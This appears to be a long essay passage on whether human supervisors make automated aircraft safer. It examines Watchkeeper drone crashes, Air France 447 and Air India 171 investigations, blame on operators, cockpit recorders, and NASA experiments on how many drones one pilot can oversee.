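WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015. The crew had launched it in fog that morning for a training flight. The weather was forecast to improve slightly but did not. When they brought the aircraft back, the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The landing radar beside the runway was out of order, so the aircraft had to land by satellite navigation.

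On each approach, the laser altimeters' beams reflected off cloud just beneath the aircraft at the connect point, so the altimeters read less than a metre when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. The software then opened the touchdown window. Twice the time limit ran out and the software aborted the landing, giving only the caution "Land Status Timeout" as the reason. After the first abort, the crew commanded another landing, which turned the aircraft back towards the start of its landing route. They had to abort manually to send it to the go-around point.

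They discussed this with the officer who had authorised the flight, and then selected the master override. This setting makes the aircraft continue through every automatic abort, although the crew can still abort by hand. The third approach went as follows:

| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | The aircraft reaches the connect point; the altimeters read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the touchdown window opens |
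| 15:49:47.2 | | The software registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48.8 | | The time limit runs out, but the override prevents an abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | The software sets the aircraft's state to "on ground" |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | The software rejects both altimeters but keeps the "on ground" state |
| 15:50:46.3 | 23 ft | The aircraft reaches the 7-metre point, and the software moves straight on to its post-landing steps |
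| 15:50:46.55 | | The tail surfaces push the nose down |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 ft | The aircraft hits the runway, 35 degrees nose down |

An ordinary manoeuvre produced the false touchdown. The aircraft was above its glide path at the connect point and dipped its nose to get back to it, at up to 12 degrees per second. The acceleration term was negative as well, but not by enough to cancel this out. If it had been −4, for example, the result would have been

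−4 − (−12) = 8

which is above the threshold.

The override turned a harmless fault into a crash. Without it, the aircraft would have gone around for a third time. The crew were under less pressure to land than they felt. The captain was worried about duty hours and approaching darkness, but the crew had about three hours of duty time left, and the airfield would most likely have extended their landing slot. The aircraft had used less than five of its roughly 14 hours of fuel. Still, two unexplained aborts are a plausible reason to use an override, and the reference cards included a procedure for landing through low cloud that required a lesser override. The override controls for altitude deviation and ground proximity were also swapped, which was a known defect.

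The crew could probably have saved the aircraft with a different intervention, pressing the abort key at almost any point on the approach. The aircraft flew for 57 seconds in the "on ground" state before the tail surfaces moved, and any abort would have reset that state to "in air" and prevented the dive. But the crew had no good reason to think they should abort, because their only warnings were a brief message about a bounce and a caution that had already appeared twice without harm.

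The inquiry identified three causal factors: the cloud, the use of the laser altimeters at a height where they could not work reliably, and the flawed software logic. It recommended changing the software so that it could not register a landing while the aircraft was in the air. The decision to fly in the forecast weather was a contributory factor. At the end of the report, the Defence Safety Authority (2016) added that the authorising officer's lack of training specific to that role on the Watchkeeper was also a contributory factor.

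The investigators could be this precise because they had much better records than the NTSB had at Nogales. They had voice recordings from the station, logs of the crew's commands, and data from the aircraft's computer, which survived the impact. But the data showed only that the software had moved from one state to another. To find out why, they needed Elbit's specification of the landing logic, which Thales and a joint venture of the two companies let them read under supervision. So even with a complete flight log, investigators may still depend on the manufacturer whose design is in question.

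WK031 had crashed at West Wales Airport a year earlier, on 16 October 2014, after a similar false touchdown. The BBC's *Aberporth airfield crash drone scrapped, says MoD report* said its crew were civilian contractors and included two former Royal Air Force pilots. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reported that they too had engaged an override before the crash. If the altimeters disagree late in the approach and the master override is on, the touchdown window opens at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in the satellite height. This happened to WK031. The software then registered a touchdown in turbulent air, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

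FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the landing system indicated a successful landing, and the crew learned that the aircraft had crashed from a "crash" call on the tower's radio frequency. They then tried to cut the engine, but it was too late to make any difference. The override had probably helped to cause the accident.

The UK's military aviation regulator issued safety advice in February 2015, and Thales wrote a note on possible modifications that June. WK006 crashed five months later. The two false touchdowns began at different stages of the approach, so a narrow fix for one might not have prevented the other. But it was known before the WK006 crew acted that the software could register a landing in mid-air.

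### WK042 and WK043: losses at sea

The Defence Safety Authority also held service inquiries into two losses in early 2017 and published the reports in 2019 as *Loss of Watchkeeper Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) (WK 042)* and *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay*.

WK042 fell into the sea on 3 February 2017 while a crew from Thales and the joint venture tested ice-detection equipment in bad weather. According to the Cambrian News' *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea*, investigators concluded that moisture had built up in one of the pitot sensors, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. This caused the automated flight system to malfunction, and the aircraft stalled. The Aviation Safety Network's user-editable entry, *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762*, also attributes the stall to inaccurate airspeed data.

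An extensive underwater search found no wreckage, although fragments later came ashore. Nobody could therefore inspect the sensor to confirm the conclusion that moisture had got into it. That conclusion may well be right, but it is less certain than the account of WK006. The crew probably had little chance to save the aircraft, because they could not take over the control surfaces from the software that was acting on the bad reading.

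WK043 was lost on 24 March 2017, about 20 minutes into a training flight in fair weather. Royal Artillery pilots were flying it under instruction from Thales. The Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* describes fluctuating engine speed and error messages soon after take-off. The crew directed the aircraft out to sea and followed the emergency procedures. They could not save it, but sending it out to sea kept the danger away from people on land. This was the only operator action in the five crashes that clearly helped.

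The inquiry attributed the loss to a computer failure and found that inadequate training had contributed. The training finding suggests that a better-prepared crew might have changed the outcome despite the failure. Janes quotes Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, who criticised both Thales and the ministry for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper".

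### Why mishap counts cannot settle the matter

These five cases are all crashes, so they leave out any occasion when a crew saved the aircraft. They may therefore make the crews look like more of a liability than they were.

Larger collections of accidents have the same gap, because they too include only mishaps. In 2006, Tvaryanas and colleagues published an analysis of 221 mishaps that the US military had with uncrewed aircraft over ten years. They used the type of classification that Carrigan and colleagues applied to Nogales, and found human causes in more than half of the cases. A sample of that size can show which kinds of error recur, but the study describes an older generation of aircraft, many of which people flew by hand.

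Two invented fleets show why this matters. Each flies the same number of hours and loses ten aircraft.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted | 100 | 5 |
| Aircraft that supervisors save | 95 | 0 |
| Aircraft lost to those faults anyway | 5 | 5 |
| Aircraft lost because of a supervisor's mistake | 5 | 5 |
| Total losses | 10 | 10 |
| Losses if there were no supervisors | 100 | 5 |

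An accident study would find ten crashes in each fleet, half of them due to human error, but its list of crashes would not include the 95 rescues by fleet A's supervisors. Because of those rescues, removing the supervisors would multiply fleet A's losses by ten, while it would halve fleet B's.

Accident rates do not isolate the crew's contribution either, although they take flying hours into account. The 2015 US Air Force figures that Hobbs and Null collected amount to one MQ-9 lost for every 25,000 flight hours. The rate for small civilian drones was far higher, at roughly one for every 330 hours. These rates combine the effects of the aircraft, the mission, the command link and the crew. Measuring the crew's contribution would require a rate for similar MQ-9s that flew similar missions with nobody at the console.

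A loss can even result from a good decision. On 11 December 2025 an experimental drone with a faulty navigation module left its permitted area over Salisbury Plain, and its operators lost control of it. They ended the flight once they had confirmed that the drone was over a safe area, according to *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N/A* (2026), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). A count of destroyed aircraft does not distinguish this loss from that of WK050.

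### Rescues on the record

Some successful interventions are on record. On 29 December 2020, a Tekever AR5, a twin-engined uncrewed aircraft, was circling near Lydd airport in Kent before landing when both engines stopped. According to the AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021), the crew in the ground control station noticed only that the aircraft did not seem to leave its orbit at the expected point. An external pilot, who was standing outside to watch the landing, saw the nose drop more than normal and realised he could not hear the engines. He tried the throttles, got no response, took control and landed the aircraft safely. The AAIB thought an onboard data error had probably shut the engines down.

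The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (February 2026) described how a Peregrine, a 200 kg uncrewed helicopter, nearly crashed in the Gulf of Oman. It was hovering automatically at 60 feet behind HMS Lancaster when a computer error sent it towards the sea. Its operators were already in position to land it by hand. One of them, Lieutenant Commander Hill, noticed the descent and took manual control, as the UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy Peregrine drone saved from crashing* also reported. The helicopter came within one or two feet of the water, and Hill estimated that it was a quarter of a second from hitting it.

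These two rescues are good evidence that a person can save an automated aircraft, but weaker evidence that a supervisor in a distant office could. Both rescuers were close enough to see the aircraft, and one noticed the failure partly by ear. With the half-second delay of a geostationary satellite link, Hill's reaction would have come too late. The Nogales crew, who could not hear their engine, did not realize it had stopped.

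People near an aircraft cannot always save it. In April 2026 a Tekever AR3 stalled at Aberporth while changing from vertical to forward flight. An observer tried to deploy its parachute, but the canopy did not have enough time to inflate. The operator's assessment was that the remote pilot had missed a check of the forward speed. The AAIB (2026) published this assessment without verifying it.

Nobody can tell how many similar rescues go unreported. The AAIB investigated the Tekever AR5 because both engines had failed, and the Navy publicised the Peregrine rescue because it was honouring the pilot. A supervisor who corrects a bad route two minutes before it matters gives nobody a reason to investigate or hand out an award. Better supervisors make these corrections earlier, so their corrections are less likely to be recorded.

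### What remote pilots remember

To find events of this kind, Hobbs and Null met remote pilots in groups of two or three and asked them to describe a hazardous situation or error, and a case in which one was corrected. The accounts of corrections make their study more useful here than an accident database. Of the 90 incidents they collected, 60 involved aircraft of between 2,000 and 15,000 pounds, 17 involved aircraft of under 400 pounds, and the other 13 involved heavier aircraft.

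In one account, a pilot trying to lower the landing gear instead pressed the emergency button that turns off the stability augmentation system, which keeps the aircraft steady. The aircraft rolled into a 20-degree bank with its nose 5 degrees down before the pilot recovered it. The pilot blamed muscle memory from earlier use of that button.

Another pilot kept the aircraft safe by not intervening. During some landings, the crew used a movable camera to check that the turns were clear. When the sensor operator swung the camera, the aircraft appeared to be turning, and the pilot had to concentrate to avoid correcting a turn that was not happening. The same kind of restraint would have saved WK050, but an accident database has no category for it.

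Many of the rescues in these reports were from hazards that people had created. The pilot who turned off the stability system was correcting his or her own slip. The out-of-date lost-link route that the next shift caught, and the manual that armed the self-destruct command from the keyboard, also began with people at the station. It would be wrong to credit supervisors with making up for failed automation in these cases, since with nobody at the console there might have been nothing to correct. The reports about weather and poor links make a better case for having someone there.

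We cannot tell from these stories how often pilots rescued an aircraft, because the pilots chose what to recount from memory and the study took only what they could make public. People may also remember their recoveries more readily than the times they made things worse. Hobbs and Null treated the results as preliminary, and one of their aims was to find out whether the method worked. They illustrated the missing data with a pyramid in which 600 minor events lie beneath each major accident. Their list of neglected research questions included how humans contribute positively to highly automated aircraft.

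Confidential reporting schemes collect some of these events as they happen, so they rely less on memory. CHIRP, a British scheme, advised pilots to check the switches on the receiving controller just before it takes over, after a report about a handover between two drone pilots. The same advice would have applied at Nogales. But these schemes still depend on someone deciding that an event is worth reporting.

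To measure a supervisor's value, operators would have to log every intervention, including those with no accident afterwards, and estimate what the aircraft would have done if left alone. The WK050 inquiry made that estimate for a single flight, after a crash. A simulator running the same flight software could make it for many flights that ended safely. Felton criticised Thales and the ministry for failing to make the most of simulation and of the data they already had.

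## Air France 447: blame on the crew and gaps in the record

The WK050 inquiry estimated what the aircraft would have done if its pilot had left it alone. French investigators made a similar estimate after Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 had three pilots and no ground control station, but the pilots were monitoring the autopilot as it flew, which is much the same job as a remote supervisor's. Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from this accident and the 1979 reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) called flight 447 the clearest example.

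### From blocked sensors to a stall

According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident authority, the A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet at night with two co-pilots at the controls. The captain had left to rest. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls switched from "normal law", in which software blocks commands that would stall the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

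The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took control and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. At 02:10:51 a synthetic voice began a continuous warning of a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept the nose up. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 02:14:28.

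A flaw in the stall warning made the captain's task harder. By design, the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, restored the readings and set the warning off again. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. The BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by then.

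### If the pilot had done nothing

The BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and found that, without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have stayed close to its altitude while rolling gradually to the left. The simulation could not continue past that point because the mathematical model was valid only within the conditions that test flights had covered. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. So someone needed to keep the wings level, but could otherwise have safely done very little for half a minute.

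Other Air France crews had faced the same failure. Between May 2008 and March 2009, pilots of the airline's A330s and similar A340s reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise, seven of them with stall warnings. After the accident, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six more cases. None of these flights crashed, which makes the crew of flight 447 look unusually poor.

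The BEA asked whether a different crew would have reacted in the same way, and concluded that for part of the sequence it would have. Crews in earlier incidents had often failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, and had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. The steep climb on flight 447 was unusual. None of the known earlier events had involved a significant departure from the flight path, which is partly why nobody had treated crews' failure to apply the procedure as urgent.

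### How blame reaches the pilot

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) first considers who controls a modern airliner. An Airbus pilot's commands go to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and, in normal law (the default flight-control mode), overrides dangerous commands. A 1986 newspaper article said the A320, an earlier Airbus, would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

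Although control has shifted to automation, US federal rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. American courts have consistently upheld this.

Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when it cannot cope. The autopilot of flight 447 met that definition, and no certificate covers the combination of autopilot and pilot, so the human was the only component that could be judged to have failed.

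The BEA listed causes that ranged from training to cockpit displays, but American news outlets led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN's report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the probes. Elish calls this kind of blame a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. Elish adds that this can happen without anyone intending it.

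Elish's point about certification is her most persuasive, and it applies directly to remote supervisors. If a drone's software counts as sound whenever it raises an alarm in time, any crash after the alarm becomes the supervisor's failure. Her point about control fits flight 447 less well. In alternate law the pilots could fly the aircraft as they liked, and the BEA found that the control surfaces moved as they commanded throughout. They had far more control than a Watchkeeper crew, but they lacked practice and a clear picture of what had gone wrong. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react, but argues that the system had left them badly placed to use it.

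Her evidence on blame consists of a few news reports, mostly American. They are enough to show the pattern but not to establish how common it is.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had explained a generation earlier, in *Ironies of Automation*, why someone in the co-pilots' position might do badly. She was writing about industrial processes, where designers automate normal running and leave abnormal conditions to the operator. This can add to the problems with the operator instead of removing them. The operator has to handle the hardest situations with little practice, because the automation does the routine work that used to keep their skills fresh.

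The right-hand co-pilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Suppose that he flew by hand for five minutes around each of them. That figure is a guess, but it gives

34 × 5 = 170 minutes ≈ 2.8 hours

or under 1 per cent of his flying time, none of it at cruising altitude.

The co-pilots had never been taught this skill, though, so it may be wrong to say they lost it. Their simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed was set just after take-off, in normal law and with no alarms. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew the stall was coming. The BEA suggests that during the real stall the co-pilot may have been aiming for a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees. He would have memorised that angle for stall warnings at take-off, and it was wrong for the altitude he was flying at.

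Better training could fix much of this for airline pilots. The problem is harder to fix for remote supervisors of aircraft that nobody ever flies by hand, because their ordinary work gives them no practice and they have to learn every skill in a simulator. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) discuss flight 447 in *The limits of almost totally safe systems* and also worry that engineers may build systems that their operators cannot understand.

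### A person can take the blame and still be useful

None of this means that airliners would be safer without pilots. Elish notes that highly automated aviation, which still has pilots, has become much safer overall. A supervisor may make flying safer and still be blamed unfairly when something goes wrong.

The safety question can be written as an inequality. Let *f* be the share of flights with a fault that would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted, *s* the chance that the supervisor then saves it, and *m* the chance that the supervisor destroys an aircraft that needed no help. The supervisor reduces losses if

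*f* × *s* > (1 − *f*) × *m*

For instance, if one flight in 100,000 has such a fault and the supervisor saves half of those aircraft, having a supervisor is worthwhile as long as the supervisor's mistakes destroy fewer than about one healthy aircraft in 200,000 flights, regardless of who is blamed for the losses.

It can still affect the numbers, because a company that expects the supervisor to take the blame has less reason to repair faults, which would lower *f*, or to pay for better displays and training, which would raise *s*. Something close to this happened before flight 447. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk to be under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed. The European regulator had reviewed the icing of the probes and decided not to require their replacement. Air France fitted the improved probes to its first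 aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. This is good evidence that everyone relied on pilots without checking whether they would do what the procedure assumed, but not that anyone wanted a scapegoat.

Another objection is that somebody has to be answerable, and a machine cannot be. Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable. But the people who design the displays, set the training budget and postpone the repairs are also human, and the term "human error" rarely refers to them.

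Pilots also rescue flights. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat people's variability as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. The operator who saved the falling Peregrine helicopter is a good example. The fifteen Air France incidents are weaker support than they seem. If those aircraft would also have stayed near their altitude without pilot input, some of the crews may have succeeded mainly by doing little.

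### Telling a supervisor from a liability shield

In this argument, a liability shield is someone who has little effect on safety but is held responsible for accidents. Job titles and regulations don't show whether someone is a liability shield or a useful supervisor, because both have formal responsibility for the flight. The following evidence could show the difference.

| Evidence | A useful supervisor | A liability shield | Flight 447 |
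|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation without the person's inputs | More flights end badly | Flights end the same way or better | Better for the first 49 seconds; unknown after that |
| The same failure, sprung on other crews | Most recover | Most fail | Earlier crews kept control, but many skipped the procedure |
| Time, information and controls | Enough to change the outcome | Authority on paper only | Full control, but confusing displays |
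| Training | Covers the failure as it really occurs | Covers an easier version or nothing | Covered it only just after take-off |
| Response to earlier incidents | The company fixes equipment too | The company only reminds the crews | Air France had begun replacing the probes |

Flight 447 falls between the two columns because the pilots could control the aircraft, but the airline had not prepared them for the emergency in which they needed to.

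Simulator trials can measure *s* if the supervisors do not know what is coming, but it takes a fair number of them. After twenty rescues in twenty attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Measuring *m* is much harder because the relevant mistakes are so rare. To show with the same confidence that supervisors destroy fewer than one healthy aircraft in 200,000 flights, an operator would need about 600,000 flights without such a loss. No simulator programme will reach that number, so the evidence has to come from the logs of ordinary flights across the industry.

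### Seventeen years in the courts

The BEA's investigations do not apportion blame, so that was left to the French courts. The pilots had died, and the criminal case was against Air France and Airbus, which both denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. A lower court acquitted the companies in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident.

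That standard is hard to meet when a pilot's decision comes between a company's mistake and the crash. A defence lawyer can always argue that a better pilot would have coped. If courts applied the standard generally, the people furthest from the controls would seldom be liable, which is the outcome Elish fears.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reported that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reported that the judges called the accident a "foretold catastrophe". The court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform airline crews properly, and Air France for failing to train pilots to deal with iced probes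 and to inform them adequately. The airline's lawyer had told the court that Air France could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary".

Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which works out at

€225,000 ÷ 228 ≈ €987 per death

Both announced that they would appeal to France's highest court, so the conviction was not final.

"Solely and entirely" goes further than the BEA's evidence about what caused the crash, because the co-pilot's own inputs put the aircraft into the climb. It is easier to defend as a judgement about who had the best chance to prevent the accident, since the companies had a year of incident reports to consider and the pilots had less than a minute to think.

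The verdict also complicates the idea of the moral crumple zone, because the court assigned the pilots no blame, though Elish expected the effect to be strongest just after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. For flight 447, the headlines about the pilots came in 2012 and the companies were convicted in 2026, so a pilot who had survived would have spent fourteen years under suspicion.

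### What the recorders left out

Flight 447's recorders lay 3,900 metres underwater for 23 months until search teams raised them in May 2011. Both were readable, and together they held about 1,300 flight parameters and two hours of cockpit audio, far more than most uncrewed aircraft would leave behind. The BEA still could not fully establish what the co-pilot flying the aircraft had seen.

The flight recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not on the right-hand display, which the pilot flying was using. Investigators reconstructed his reading from data in other computers and from maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by radio. They concluded that the right-hand probe froze at about 02:10:04, thawed at least briefly, and was clear for good by 02:10:46. Two patterns of freezing fitted the evidence and investigators could not tell which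 had occurred, so what his display showed is only partly known for about 42 seconds.

The flight director matters more because it draws two crossbars on the main display, and a pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol on them will follow whatever path the system has selected. The recorder did not store the position of the bars, so the BEA had to calculate it. The bars disappeared and came back several times. At 02:10:26 they returned in a mode that called for a climb at 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. This lasted ten seconds, for which the BEA could calculate only the highest possible position of the horizontal bar. From 02:10:47 until 02:11:40, during most of the long stall warning, the bars called for a climb at 1,400 feet per minute.

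The BEA thinks the co-pilot was likely trying to follow the bars. If he was, the aircraft's guidance was prompting him to keep the nose up in a stall. The BEA also considers it possible that he was instead following his memory of the take-off procedure or reacting to a fear of flying too fast. These influences could have acted together.

How much blame belongs to the design depends partly on which of these accounts is right. The procedure for lost airspeed told crews to switch off the flight directors, and this crew did not. But Airbus had designed the flight director bars to come back automatically, while the autopilot stayed off until a pilot re-engaged it. The BEA questioned whether the automatic return was suitable, and pointed out that bars seem more trustworthy when they disappear and then reappear.

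The record of the warning messages has a similar gap. The central display had room for seven lines of text, and a pilot had to clear the first messages to see the rest. The BEA could list the messages the computers generated, but it could not tell whether anyone had cleared any of them, so it did not know which ones were on the screen.

### Air India 171: a switch and two pairs of hands

On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026).

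India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report the following month. The flight data showed the two fuel control switches going from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, just after take-off, and then back to "run" about ten seconds later. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The bureau did not identify the speakers.

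A flight data recorder stores the electrical state of a switch, which cannot show who moved the switch or whether they did so deliberately. The recording alone cannot even prove that anyone moved it, since an electrical fault might produce the same signal. The exchange between the pilots suggests that one of them believed the other had moved it, but each would have had reasons to say what he said whether or not it was true.

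More than a year later, the investigation was still open. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reported in late July that the minister Murlidhar Mohol had told parliament investigators had so far found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism. *Air India Crash* (2026) reported that they were still examining the thrust control module at the manufacturer's facility in Seattle, and quoted Mohol as saying the final report was in its last stages. The report had not appeared by 3 August, when the German aviation site aero.de published *Indien* (2026).

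The finding about the locks makes an accidental knock less likely, because a pilot has to lift each switch over a catch before moving it. It does not show which pilot might have moved the switches, and it does not rule out an electrical fault elsewhere, which is the explanation the Federation of Indian Pilots favours. Chitra, in *FPJ Exclusive*, describes simulator tests by the federation which suggest that the switches were still at "run" in the first seconds of the flight. Such tests can cast doubt on the official timing, but they are weaker evidence for a particular electrical fault, because a simulator reproduces only the faults programmed into it.

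### Cameras in the cockpit

In 2011 the French investigators asked ICAO to require passenger flights to carry an image recorder that captures the whole instrument panel, with strict rules to keep the pictures confidential. They also asked regulators to make flight data recorders store the position of the crossbars and the readings on the right-hand display.

The extra measurements alone would have filled most of the gaps in the record of flight 447. A camera would also have recorded what the screen displayed, which may differ from what the computer sent to it. On Air India 171, a camera filming only the instrument panel might have missed the fuel switches, which are between the seats, below the thrust levers. It would have had to film the pilots' hands to settle who moved the switches.

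Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras. They object to constant surveillance at work, and they fear that recordings will leak or that airlines and lawyers will use them against crews. Air France's pilots already had some protection for flight data, which is much easier to make anonymous than video. Under a 1974 agreement, the airline could identify the crew behind a recording only under specific conditions, and could not use the data to monitor individual pilots.

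A road accident shows that the fear is reasonable. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver was at the wheel. Elish describes how American television repeatedly showed footage from inside the car, in which the driver looked down until just before the impact. The footage was accurate but showed only the human part of the failure. Coverage soon concentrated on the driver, and the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months after the crash, an NTSB report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and how the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

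This is a good argument against publishing such recordings but a weaker one against making them, because investigators could withhold the images from the public, as they generally do with cockpit sound. The lack of a camera also has not protected the pilots of Air India 171, who have been under public suspicion for more than a year without any images that might clear one or both of them.

Ground stations could avoid part of the dispute. Their displays are ordinary computer screens, and software can save exactly what each one displayed without filming anybody. That would resolve the question about the crossbars. Identifying who was using a control is still difficult if two people share a console, and would require either separate log-ins or a camera pointed at the keys.

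## NASA, Wing and Wisk experiments: how many aircraft one person can supervise

A supervisor can save an aircraft only if they are free when it needs help. Someone responsible for twenty aircraft may be busy with another one, so giving each supervisor more aircraft tends to lower *s*, the chance of a rescue in the inequality for whether a supervisor makes flying safer. Companies want each supervisor to handle more aircraft because it lowers the cost of each flight. The industry writes 1:N for one person supervising N aircraft, and m:N for a team of m people sharing N aircraft.

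### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate the largest workable N with a formula called fan-out:

N = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

NT is the time an aircraft can safely fly without attention. IT is the time the aircraft then needs from the supervisor, and WT is the time it waits because the supervisor is busy or has not noticed the problem.

Suppose that each aircraft can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. If no aircraft has to wait for attention, one supervisor can handle 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 aircraft, because the supervisor can attend to three others while the first one flies alone. If each aircraft waits 1.5 minutes, the number falls to 9 ÷ (3 + 1.5) + 1 = 3.

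Fan-out is useful for routine work that recurs at regular intervals. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used it to calculate a theoretical best fleet size for inspecting buildings before testing pilots with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. But because the formula uses averages, it is less useful for emergencies, which happen at irregular intervals.

### A second emergency during the first

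Take an invented fleet of 20 aircraft, each of which needs five minutes of urgent help once in ten hours, at a random moment. When one of them calls for help, the chance that at least one of the other 19 calls during the same five minutes is

1 − e^(−19 × 5 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.15

This supervisor gets two calls an hour and spends only ten minutes of each hour on them. Even so, a second aircraft would call for help during about two of the 16 calls in an eight-hour shift. The fan-out formula does not account for these overlaps. Each aircraft flies alone for 595 minutes between five-minute calls, so the formula allows 595 ÷ 5 + 1 = 120 aircraft. With that many, the supervisor would be handling emergencies all day without a break, and the chance of a second call during any one of them would be 63 per cent.

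The 15 per cent figure also depends on the emergencies being independent, which they often are not. A thunderstorm or a failed mobile network can affect every aircraft in the area at once. If all 20 aircraft needed help at the same time, the last would wait 95 minutes. With 15 aircraft, the last would still wait 70 minutes, so reducing the fleet doesn't help much. Either the aircraft must be able to fly safely without help for that long, or the supervisor needs a single command that makes all of them safe.

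### Two conflicts at once

NASA's Ames Research Center in California has tested what happens when two aircraft need the same pilot at the same time. In *Multi-UAS HITL*, Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) had pilots control one, three and five simulated aircraft, modelled on the MQ-9 Reaper, for 40 minutes each. The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over assigned areas, watched for events on the ground and avoided other traffic. A detect-and-avoid system warned them of approaching aircraft and suggested safe headings. They could work with only one aircraft at a time, and a banner alerted them to conflicts involving the others.

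| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to one conflict, aircraft in focus | 12.3 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to one conflict, aircraft out of focus | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Response to two conflicts at once, aircraft in focus | 14.2 s | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Response to two conflicts at once, aircraft out of focus | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Assigned areas covered, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
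| Time spent circling beyond what the task required | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |
| Self-rated workload score | 32 | 66 | 76 |

When two conflicts occurred at the same time, the aircraft out of focus waited 11 to 13 seconds longer for a response than the one in focus. Pilots took about that long to respond to a single conflict, which suggests that they handled the two one after the other. The delay was almost the same with five aircraft as with three.

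A 30-second response was usually fast enough, because the simultaneous conflicts began with an alert 55 seconds before the aircraft would come too close. Pilots were responsible for no losses of the required separation with one aircraft, one with three and two with five. These were about 1 per cent of the conflicts with three aircraft and 2 per cent with five, too few cases to establish a trend. Two happened because the pilot returned to course too soon, and one, with five aircraft, because the pilot responded slowly.

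The results cover 15 pilots. Rorie and colleagues excluded another pilot, whose response times and losses of separation were extreme. Excluding outliers is a common way to stop one person from distorting an average, but an operator deciding on a safe ratio also needs to know how its slowest supervisors perform.

With more aircraft, the pilots mostly kept up with the traffic but fell behind on less urgent work. With five aircraft instead of three, they covered about three more areas, but the aircraft overstayed nearly three times as long. One pilot called five "definitely the workload max" and recommended short shifts. The station had no automation for managing several aircraft, so a better station might let one pilot supervise more. Rorie and colleagues suggested agreeing in advance that a second aircraft will avoid traffic by itself if the pilot is busy with the first.

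### Waiting for the radio

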